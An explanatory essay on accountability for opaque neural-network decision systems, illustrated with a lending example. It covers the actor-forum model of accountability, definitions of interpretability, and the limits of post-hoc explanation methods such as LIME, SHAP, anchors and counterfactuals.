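# Accountability for opaque deep-learning systems: explaining decisions and verifying data, objectives and constraints

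## What does accountability require when a neural network decides?

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use computer models to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. Many of these models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by working through past examples; no programmer writes out the rules. Deep learning uses neural networks that stack many layers of these numbers. Deep networks often predict well, but even the people who build them often cannot explain how a network reached a given prediction. Accountability researchers study who must answer for a decision made this way, to whom, and what would count as an answer.

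### An actor and a forum

"Accountability" is a loose word. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article about the European Union, compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament or a court.

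Account giving has three phases. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did. A debate follows, in which the forum can challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. (He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries can get people redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.) On this definition, a company that publishes its source code is transparent but not accountable if nobody is entitled to question it.

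Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applied the scheme to algorithms in government. She points out that the actor is still human, whether it is the firm that builds the system, the agency that buys it or the official who relies on it. She also uses the American sentencing case of Eric Loomis to show how a failure in the first phase spoils the other two. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, recounts that before sentencing Loomis, a Wisconsin court ordered a risk assessment from COMPAS, commercial software that scores from one to ten how likely a defendant is to offend again. The judge cited the result in justifying a six-year prison term. The company treats its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could question how the software had reached its scores. That left him almost nothing to put before an appeal court. Wisconsin's Supreme Court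 nonetheless found no breach of his right to due process.

### How a lender trains a network

Suppose a lender wants a network that scores loan applicants by risk. The lender starts with examples, say 200,000 of its past loans. Each example has inputs, such as income, debts and payment history, and a label, the answer the network should learn to predict. Here the label is 1 if the borrower defaulted within two years and 0 if not.

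The inputs enter the network's first layer as numbers. Each unit in that layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last unit produces a number *p* between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the probability of default. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless.

To train the network, the lender needs a training objective, a quantity for the computer to minimise. A common choice gives each predicted default probability *p* a penalty of −ln *p* if the borrower defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) if the borrower repaid, then averages the penalties over all the loans. For a borrower who defaulted, a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The computer works out whether slightly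 increasing each weight would raise or lower the average penalty, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times, and no person chooses the individual weights.

The lender then tests the network on loans it held back from training. As *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes, the loss on known data is only an estimate of how the model will do in practice. The estimate can be badly wrong if the population changes or if the model relies on a confounding pattern peculiar to the old data.

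The network's output is still a score, which the lender turns into a decision by setting a threshold. If a default costs the lender $10,000 and a good loan earns it $1,000, lending breaks even at a default risk of one in eleven, about 0.09. The lender therefore refuses an applicant who scores 0.10 and approves one who scores 0.08. If its profit margin rose, it could approve the first applicant with the same network weights. So people chose the examples, the label, the inputs, the objective and the threshold, and the computer calculated the weights.

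### Secrecy, complexity and the way networks compute

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it turns inputs into outputs, because it is secret, too complex, or both. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. The lender may know why an application failed and decline to say. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow" opacity because only the affected person doesn't know the reason. Chesterman observes that a court can remedy it by ordering disclosure. Even a very simple model can be opaque in this way.

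A court order granting access to a neural network would not make it less complex. A large network can have hundreds of layers and millions of weights, and Busuioc argues that a person may have access to all of them and still not understand how they interact. Ordinary software can also become complicated after years of additions by different people, but Chesterman thinks expert witnesses can usually explain it.

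Experts face a further difficulty with deep networks because of how the models compute. A network builds its own intermediate features from the inputs, and those features need not match any concept that people use. In image recognition, early layers tend to respond to edges and simple gradients, and later layers combine these into more elaborate patterns. These patterns are often unintuitive even when researchers make them visible. A unit in the lender's network might respond to a combination of income, age of oldest account and month of application that no loan officer has a name for. Chesterman calls such systems "naturally" opaque. He sees three ways to deal with them: find new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions have no explanation, or keep machines out of certain decisions.

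Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, add a more mundane cause, "unwitting" opacity, in which the people who built and ran the system never thought to record what they did. If a lender kept no record of why it counted defaults over two years rather than five, or of who approved the threshold, no amount of technical work on the network will recover that information.

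Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, denies that any system is wholly inscrutable. He argues that whoever deploys a model has judged it fit for some purpose and can be made to state the grounds for that judgement. He attributes opacity to power and design choices, and calls it malpractice when a badly understood system causes harm. His argument is persuasive about the decision to deploy a model, but less helpful for explaining how the model reached a particular score. Kroll himself grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand.

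### What the applicant asks and what the regulator asks

The lender has refused an applicant who scored 0.10, and she wants to know why. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), a report by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, breaks that request into three questions, listed in the first three rows below. A regulator looking at the same lender would ask different questions.

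| Who asks | Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Which facts about me counted most? | Her file, and how the score moves as its entries change |
| Applicant | Would a different income have changed the decision? | A rerun of the network on an altered file |
| Applicant | Why did someone much like me get a loan? | A comparison of two files and two scores |
| Regulator | What data did the lender train on? | The data set, with records of where it came from |
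| Regulator | What target did it train for? | The definition of the label and the training objective |
| Regulator | Do forbidden inputs play a part? | The list of inputs, and tests over many applicants |
| Regulator | Did everyone face the same rule? | A log of decisions, and proof of which rule was in force |

The applicant asks about her own output and perhaps one other person's. An explanation produced after training, by a separate method, is called a post-hoc explanation, and one that covers a single output is called a local explanation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that such explanations don't require opening the network, because varying the inputs and watching the output shows which facts were influential. The regulator asks how the lender made and ran the system. Answering these questions requires verification, which means checking the lender's claims against evidence that the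 lender cannot simply assert. The ban on certain inputs is a constraint, a rule that the system must satisfy whatever its objective. The requirement that one rule be fixed in advance and used for everybody is called procedural regularity.

Explaining a decision and verifying the data and objective behind it are separate tasks, and doing one does not accomplish the other. Suppose a loan applicant learns, correctly, that her existing debts pushed her score from 0.07 to 0.10. If the lender had labelled its old loans by whether a loan officer thought they looked sound, instead of by whether the borrower repaid, the network would be imitating loan officers, and she might still receive the same explanation about her debts. A regulator could hold the entire data set and still not know why she scored 0.10.

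Explaining a decision and verifying a system's constraints overlap somewhat when the constraint forbids using an input such as race. If changing only the applicant's recorded race flips a lender's decision, that one case shows that race mattered. If the decision doesn't change, the test clears the lender for that file only.

A lending dispute in Massachusetts raised questions about both explaining decisions and verifying how models are built and used. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations described in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The state alleged that Earnest had trained its lending models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions and had never tested them for unequal effects on different groups. One input was the average default rate at the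 applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Another allegation concerned a rule that automatically refused people on the basis of immigration status. According to ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025), "knockout" rules of this kind rejected applicants early in a three-stage process, so explaining only the risk score could have missed the step that decided the outcome. The allegation about explanation was that Earnest sent refused applicants inaccurate notices, which kept them from understanding their own creditworthiness. The other allegations would have stood even if every notice had been accurate.

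### Whether explanation is enough

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that explaining individual decisions is not enough, and that outsiders should look mainly at how people made the system. Kroll wants policy to bring out the assumptions and choices behind a system "rather than seeking explanations for each behaviour". He argues that an individual right to explanation leaves group effects unexamined and does nothing about the imbalance of power between a person and a lender. Cobbe and colleagues add that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or in a bad assumption made during design, and that explanations shift the work of policing a system onto the people it has turned down.

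Most recently, the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosing a system's objective or its training data permits real scrutiny even when nobody can follow the computation. They would begin with an error profile, which for the lender means how often it refuses people who would have repaid and how often it accepts people who default, overall and for each group. Publishing those rates gives away no trade secret and helps nobody cheat. Because a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, Cofone and Strandburg accept that some of the figures will be estimates, and they would require the lender to disclose how it made them.

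Other writers treat explanation as central to accountability. Busuioc supports audits, certification and impact assessments, but says that these "alone fail to address the key issue", which is the rationale of the individual decision. Without that rationale, a person cannot object that the model has misrepresented her. Busuioc is writing about public bodies, whose legitimacy depends on giving reasons, so her argument applies only partly to private lenders. Müller's argument applies fully to both. He says that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal is asking for a justification, and that a causal account of the computation does not yet provide one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* draws a related contrast between reliability, which concerns a model's overall track record, and contestability, which is the ability to show that an individual decision is wrong and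 have it changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who want statistical evidence and mathematical guarantees alongside explanation, concede that statistics cannot assign blame or innocence for a particular decision.

Both camps can appeal to Bovens. The actor must explain its conduct, and the lender's conduct includes both turning this woman down and choosing, a year earlier, what the network would learn to predict. Much of the disagreement is over who the forum is. A regulator can demand the data and impose a fine, but may never look at her file, which is almost all she cares about. Bovens allows a single person to be a forum, and another body may impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman reports and parliament acts. But she must be able to question the lender, and her objection must be able to lead to consequences for the lender.

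## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable?

A regulator worried about the lender's network could require lenders to use interpretable models instead. To enforce that rule, the regulator would have to know which models count as interpretable, and researchers have never agreed on this. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and that they wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still describes the formal conditions for interpretability as an open question.

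The lender could train any of three models on its 200,000 old loans. The first is a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ending in a default risk. Its first question is whether the applicant's debts exceed 40% of her income. If they do, the next question is whether she missed a payment in the past year; if they don't, it is whether her oldest account is less than two years old. The second model is a tree with twelve levels and 4,095 questions, of which any one applicant answers only twelve. The third is a deep network with 50 inputs, four layers of 500 units and one output, which gives it 775,500 weights.

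### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton separates transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which can be informative without revealing the mechanism. He divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model at once and work through a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if people can prove things about its training procedure, such as that it always converges to a single solution.

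| Test | Small tree | Large tree | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person take in the whole model? | Yes, 3 questions | No, 4,095 questions | No, 775,500 weights |
| Can a person work out one decision by hand? | Yes, 2 questions | Yes, 12 questions | No, 775,500 multiplications |
| Does each part make sense separately? | Yes | Yes, if the inputs do | The inputs may, the weights don't |
| Do people know what training will produce? | Yes, some algorithms provably find a minimal tree | Partly, the procedure is simple but may miss the best tree | No, the result depends on random starting weights |

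The large tree fails the first test and passes the second because a tree can grow much faster than the path through it. Lipton suggests treating size and path length as two subtypes of simulatability. For the network, someone who did one multiplication every five seconds would need about 45 days to compute a single score. Size matters more than the type of model. A network with three inputs and two hidden units has eight weights, and most people would find it easier to take in than the large tree. Lipton therefore denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable by nature. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows him and treats ordinary decision trees as simulatable only after capping their depth.

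Researchers also disagree about how the three kinds of transparency relate. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton treats them as separate, which seems right. Suppose the small tree's first question were whether "feature 17", a blend of the original inputs, exceeds 0.4. Anyone could follow the tree without knowing what it was about, so it would be simulatable but not decomposable. Even parts that look meaningful can mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

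Post-hoc explanations include verbal reasons, pictures of what a network responds to, and similar past cases. Deep networks may rank highest on this measure because researchers can use their rich learned representations to find similar cases. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this sense, since nobody can inspect how a brain works. He also warns that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy their audience may produce plausible but false ones, much as admissions officers have cited "leadership" to explain choices that were based on race or gender.

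### Interpretable to whom, and for what?

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They argue that people need it when the problem is incompletely specified, meaning that something they care about is missing from the objective or the tests. For example, nobody can list every confounding pattern that might make a credit score discriminatory, so somebody has to check the reasoning. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A statistician can calculate how uncertain a default rate estimated from a few hundred loans is, but can't do the same for a kind of unfairness that the lender never thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for explanation where mistakes are harmless, or where people already trust a system after long study and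 real use, as with aircraft collision avoidance.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" proposes three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, experts do the real task, such as lawyers looking for discrimination in loan files, and researchers measure whether the explanations help, ideally in comparison with explanations written by other people. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people, who might predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a proxy, such as the number of questions in a decision tree. This avoids the expense of human experiments, but its results mean little unless earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding.

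These levels could easily rank the three models differently. If the proxy is "any decision tree", the two trees tie for first and the network comes last. In a prediction task, people who saw only the relevant path might do almost as well with the large tree as with the small one. Lawyers looking for discrimination might do worst with the large tree, where a bad pattern could be scattered over hundreds of branches, and better with the network if it came with good explanations, but only the experiment would show whether they did.

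Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks interpretability can have no all-purpose definition because it depends on the domain. She says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For data like loan files, she often favours sparse models, since people can handle only about seven items at once. She describes a spectrum from models that let people see how all the variables work together to models with one light constraint, such as that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise. A deep network with that constraint is arguably better than a large tree with a branch where an extra missed payment lowers the risk.

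Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models of this kind, whose own structure serves as the explanation, and objects to attaching a separate explanation to an opaque model. Her objection concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. She argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

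Some researchers want a definition that they can test mathematically. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) begin with whether a particular user can predict the model's output. For example, the user might read an application in familiar terms and predict the decision. The model passes if the prediction matches its output, translated into the user's terms, for every possible application. Barbiero and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because someone might predict every output without understanding how the model works. Checking every case is also impractical, because even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. They therefore add further conditions, including that the model's concepts mean the same as the user's and that the model has a form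 the user can reason about. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers its own definition but quotes a 2023 claim by Murphy that a universal mathematical definition will never exist.

### Reverse-engineering a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take a trained network as it is and try to work out how it computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many in the field assume that a network's intermediate features combine into structured circuits, and that these circuits carry out algorithms people can at least partly understand. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this causal account with the surface-level attributions common elsewhere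 in explainability research.

If those assumptions hold, the deep network ranks low only because people can't read it yet. But even a complete circuit diagram would have limits as evidence. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that a more detailed account of a network still describes only the network. It might show exactly how irregular income raised an applicant's score without showing that irregular income makes people default.

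### Formal conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the developer Guide Labs, give a definition precise enough to build to, and used it to train a language model called Steerling-8B. They begin with the question that an explanation has to answer. Let ℓ be the model's raw output score, before it becomes a probability. If the question is how much input *i* mattered, the answer is

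α*ᵢ* = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without input *i*).

If the question is which human-understandable concepts produced the score, the answer is a sum,

ℓ = Σ φ*_c* + ρ,

where φ*_c* is the contribution of concept *c* and ρ is the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Each concept pairs a variable inside the model, *z_c*, with a description for people, *m_c*.

Madsen and colleagues call either kind of answer an attribution. They define inherent interpretability relative to a type of attribution, a set of interventions (changes to inputs or concepts), a tolerance ξ and a coverage threshold ζ. The training procedure has to produce models that meet five conditions:

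1. Nativeness: the variables in the attribution are part of the computation that produces ℓ.
2. Agreement: |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ for each intervention, where Δℓ is the change seen on rerunning the model and Δ̂ℓ is the change predicted from the attribution alone.
3. Validity: training prepared the model for interventions of this kind.
4. Interpretation: each description *m_c* accurately states what *z_c* encodes.
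5. Coverage: the attributed variables account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the residual ρ.

Agreement and validity together make up their definition of a faithful attribution.

The definitions concern language models, but they also apply to the lender's network. A default risk of 0.10 corresponds to log-odds of ℓ = ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.20. Suppose the network splits this into +0.60 for heavy debts, +0.30 for a short credit history, −2.80 for steady income and a residual of −0.30. Under this attribution, setting the debt concept to zero should lower ℓ by 0.60, to −2.80, which is a risk of about 0.06. If the lender reruns the network with that change and ℓ falls by 0.55, the error is 0.05 and the attribution passes at ξ = 0.1. If ℓ falls by only 0.20, the error is 0.40 and the attribution fails. Ignoring signs, the three concepts account for 3.70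 of the 4.00 units of total contribution, so coverage is 92.5%.

An attribution can pass these numerical tests even when a concept is mislabelled. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The attribution correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but a reader would never learn that gender was involved. Checking the labels requires studies with people, so even this formal definition depends partly on the kind of experiment Doshi-Velez and Kim called for.

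Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the whole model. Their guarantee avoids Rudin's argument because it covers only specified interventions, and an explanation can be exactly right about those without reproducing everything else the model does. A neural network can also rank above a decision tree by this standard, which reverses the usual order. If every past application stated an income, an ordinary tree of any size has no trained response to a missing one, so it fails validity for that intervention. A network trained with some inputs hidden can pass. The weakness for accountability is that someone has to choose the interventions, ξ and ζ, and a lender allowed to choose them could make the test easy to pass.

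### Is interpretability the right thing to ask for?

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan objects to the whole pursuit of interpretability. She argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property captures it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that making it the goal mistakes one possible solution for the problem. A regulator concerned about discrimination could compare refusal rates between groups without interpreting the model. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan separates causes from justifications, as Müller does, because tracing a path through a network is like answering "why did you say that?" with an account of one's neurons. Krishnan does not claim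 to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find her point about alternative solutions compelling but don't think it follows that people should stop defining the term. They define it by separating explanation from understanding. On their view, a list of all 775,500 multiplications explains the applicant's score even if nobody understands the list. Interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one, perhaps by narrowing it to a single case. This partly answers the charge of vagueness, though they accept that what counts as "understandable" still varies from person to person.

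In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) largely accept that interpretability should serve other goals, and propose judging research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. They cite researchers who used interpretability methods to find mislabelled training examples and improve accuracy, which would matter to a lender whose training data contained such errors. But they also cite a benchmark for steering language models on which simple prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods.

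Krishnan's argument is strongest when people can say in advance what they want from a model, since they should then usually measure it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal definitions. But when people can't specify what they want, reading a model may reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. For example, an auditor who compares refusal rates by race and sex could miss a penalty on applicants from certain colleges, but anyone reading a three-question decision tree would see it.

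The refused applicant may want a reason for its own sake, and Krishnan's distinction between causes and justifications applies to readable models too. She can see from the small tree that debts above 40% of her income counted against her, but not why the lender is entitled to draw the line there.

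## What can an explanation of one decision show?

A lender that keeps its deep network can still send each refused applicant a post-hoc explanation. The usual methods work on almost any model. Some measure how sensitive the score is to each input, and others run altered copies of the applicant's file through the network and summarise the results. The applicant receives a short statement about a function with 775,500 weights and has to decide what she can conclude from it.

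### Gradients, LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The simplest explanation is the gradient, a list of how fast the score would change if each input changed very slightly. For the applicant who scored 0.10, the score might rise by 0.004 for each extra $1,000 of debt and fall by 0.002 for each extra $1,000 of income. The computer calculates these rates much as it does in training, but for the inputs instead of the weights. Strictly, a gradient describes only tiny changes. For a decision tree, it is zero almost everywhere, because the output does not change until an input crosses one of the tree's cut-offs.

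LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), covers a wider neighbourhood. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the network on each, and then fits a simple model *s*, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results. It chooses *s* to minimise

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *s*(*z*)]²,

where *f* is the network, the sum runs over the altered files *z*, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets less like the original file. The applicant sees the weights in *s*. Somebody has to decide how quickly π shrinks, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation describes.

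LIME is a feature attribution, meaning that it gives each input a share of the output. So is SHAP, for which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let *v*(*J*) be the network's average output when the inputs in a set *J* keep the applicant's values and the others take values drawn at random from a reference population. With *d* inputs, the share of input *i* is

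Φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*J*|! (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* with *i* added) − *v*(*J*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *J* that leaves out *i*, and |*J*| is the number of inputs in *J*. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Reveal the applicant's inputs one at a time, note how much the average output moves when input *i* appears, and take the mean over every possible order. The shares add up to the gap between her output and the population average.

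A hypothetical model *f* has two yes-or-no inputs, low income and a missed payment. Each is true of half of all applicants, independently of the other. The model gives a risk score of 1 to applicants with both problems and 0 to everyone else, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The average score is 0.25. For an applicant with both problems, low income adds 0.25 if it is considered first, because the average score among people with low incomes is 0.5. If it is considered after the missed payment, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1 and adds 0.5. The mean of these two increases is 0.375, and by symmetry the missed payment also gets 0.375. Together with the average score of 0.25, the two inputs' shares add up to the applicant's score of 1.

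Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only additive attribution with three properties. The shares must add up correctly, a missing input must get no share, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. This result holds only once someone has decided what "missing" means, so it does not prove that SHAP gives the right answer. The common "interventional" version draws values for the missing inputs without regard to the ones it keeps, so it may run the network on a 19-year-old whose bank account has been open for 30 years.

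Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule, such as "debts above $30,000 and no account older than two years", that the applicant satisfies and that usually leads to the same decision she received. Its precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get that decision, perhaps 95%. Its coverage is the share of the population who satisfy the rule, perhaps 3%.

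A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Ideally a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would work, though they note that several different counterfactuals may be more useful than the closest one. In practice, software searches for a similar input that gets the opposite decision, and it cannot guarantee that no closer one exists.

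### How much an explanation rules out

Suppose the lender in the two-input example is using a different model, *g*, which scores 1 if both problems are present, 1 if neither is, and −0.5 if exactly one is. (The scores are not probabilities, so they can be negative.) The average score is again 0.25. The average among people with low incomes is also 0.25, so income adds nothing if it comes first and 0.75 if it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives income 0.375, and the missed payment gets the same.

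| | Score under *f* | Score under *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 1, refused | 1, refused |
| Low income only | 0, approved | −0.5, approved |
| Missed payment only | 0, approved | −0.5, approved |
| Neither problem | 0, approved | 1, refused |
| SHAP values for an applicant with both | 0.375 and 0.375 | 0.375 and 0.375 |

An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets the same score and the same SHAP values from either model, but *g* also leads the lender to refuse applicants with neither problem. The other methods don't help her either. She could receive the same counterfactual under both models, that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. The rule "low income" has a precision of 50% under both. If she fixed both problems, she would get the loan under *f* but be refused again under *g*.

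She can still rule out a model that ignores income, but not *g*. Algebra shows that any model giving her a score of 1 and these two SHAP values must give both kinds of one-problem applicant the same score, *t*, and must give the applicant with neither problem a score of −2*t*. For *f*, *t* is 0, and for *g* it is −0.5.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general test. Let *F* be the class of functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows about it. She learns that the output for her own file *x*₀ is *f*(*x*₀), which leaves the set

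*P* = all functions *h* in *F* with *h*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀).

After receiving the explanation, she can narrow *P* to the set *E* of members for which the same explanation is valid at *x*₀. Günther and colleagues call the explanation non-trivial if *E* is smaller than *P*. An explanation can meet this condition and still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats anyone. For example, the gradient of a small decision tree is almost always zero, and learning that it is zero rules out only trees with a cut-off at exactly the applicant's values.

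The main definition therefore concerns predictions for other people. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over a random draw of *n* people, some function in *P* produces a set of outputs for them that no function in *E* can match. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every set of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. The applicant then cannot conclude anything with certainty about how the model treats anyone in the sample that she could not already conclude from her refusal alone.

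Whether an explanation passes depends on *F*. If she knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole model. If she also knows its slope, the gradient is useless again, because every candidate has the same gradient. Günther and colleagues proved which explanations are informative for the classes in the table below, assuming numerical data spread continuously over the possible values.

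| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | A function whose gradient is bounded and cannot change too fast, or a polynomial with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
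| Anchor with precision of 100% | | A tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth, or a function that cannot change too fast, if the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, certainly the closest | | Any of the classes named for other counterfactuals |

The proof for gradients assumes that *F* contains every differentiable function. Given any finite sample of other applicants and any function *h* that gives our applicant her actual score, we want to build a function *k* that agrees with *h* on the whole sample but has the same gradient at *x*₀ as the lender's real model.

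Call the real model's gradient at *x*₀ *w*, and *h*'s gradient there *u*. With probability 1 nobody in the sample has exactly her file, so there is some distance *r* within which she is alone. Let *b* be a smooth bump that equals 1 very close to her file and falls to 0 by distance *r*. Then define

*k*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) (*w* − *u*) · (*x* − *x*₀).

At *x*₀ the added term is zero, so *k* gives her the right score. The slope of that term at *x*₀ is *w* − *u*, so the gradient of *k* there is *u* + (*w* − *u*) = *w*, which matches the explanation. Beyond distance *r* the added term is zero, so *k* agrees with *h* on everyone in the sample. Since *h* could have been any function that gives her the right score, the gradient does not restrict the scores of the people in the sample.

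The construction fails if there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. The function *k* has to turn from slope *w* back to slope *u* within the distance *r*, which takes a very sharp bend when *r* is tiny. If *F* excludes functions with such sharp bends, the gradient at her file also constrains the gradient at files close to hers, and a random sample has some chance of including people with such files.

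The SHAP values at *x*₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers, so SHAP is less robust than its averaging over the whole population makes it look. In the two-input example, most other applicants shared a value with her. When inputs are continuous, practically nobody else has debts of exactly $31,482.17, and a deep enough tree can give each person in the sample a tiny compartment of their own without changing her SHAP values. The result holds even for models that add up a separate tree for each input. For those models, SHAP correctly reports how much her exact income contributed, compared with the average contribution, but a slightly different income need not contribute a similar amount.

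More explanations don't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues extended the negative results to any finite number of explanations, provided their anchors don't overlap.

A regulator might worry less about these theorems for three reasons, each with limits. First, the theorems concern only whether the recipient can strictly exclude some behaviour. An explanation that made a model like *g* very unlikely without excluding it would not count as informative, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. Second, a network with a fixed number of weights is not an arbitrary function. Once its weights are bounded, its size limits how sharply the function can bend, although that limit could be far too loose to help. Third, loan files contain many yes-or-no entries, for which SHAP can be formally informative, as shown above. But for models that are constant on each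 cell of a grid, the proof uses a sample with someone in every cell, and 50 yes-or-no inputs make about 10¹⁵ cells.

Still, the negative results apply even when the lender is well-intentioned and its explanations are exact. They also set only a minimum standard. The SHAP values in the two-input example meet that standard but leave the applicant unable to tell a sensible model from an absurd one.

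### When the methods disagree

Different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same decision, so a recipient may not be able to check one explanation against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

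The interviewees cared most about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each pushed the score up or down. They cared less about exact values, which they thought were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. If one lists debts, income and account age and the other lists debts, postcode and income, they agree on two out of three. A stricter measure counts an input only if it also has the same rank and sign in both lists, so in this example only debts could count.

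They then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained with four data sets. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk levels from seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on a credit data set with 20 inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored a few large patches, but two gradient methods that scored every pixel had a rank correlation of 0.001.

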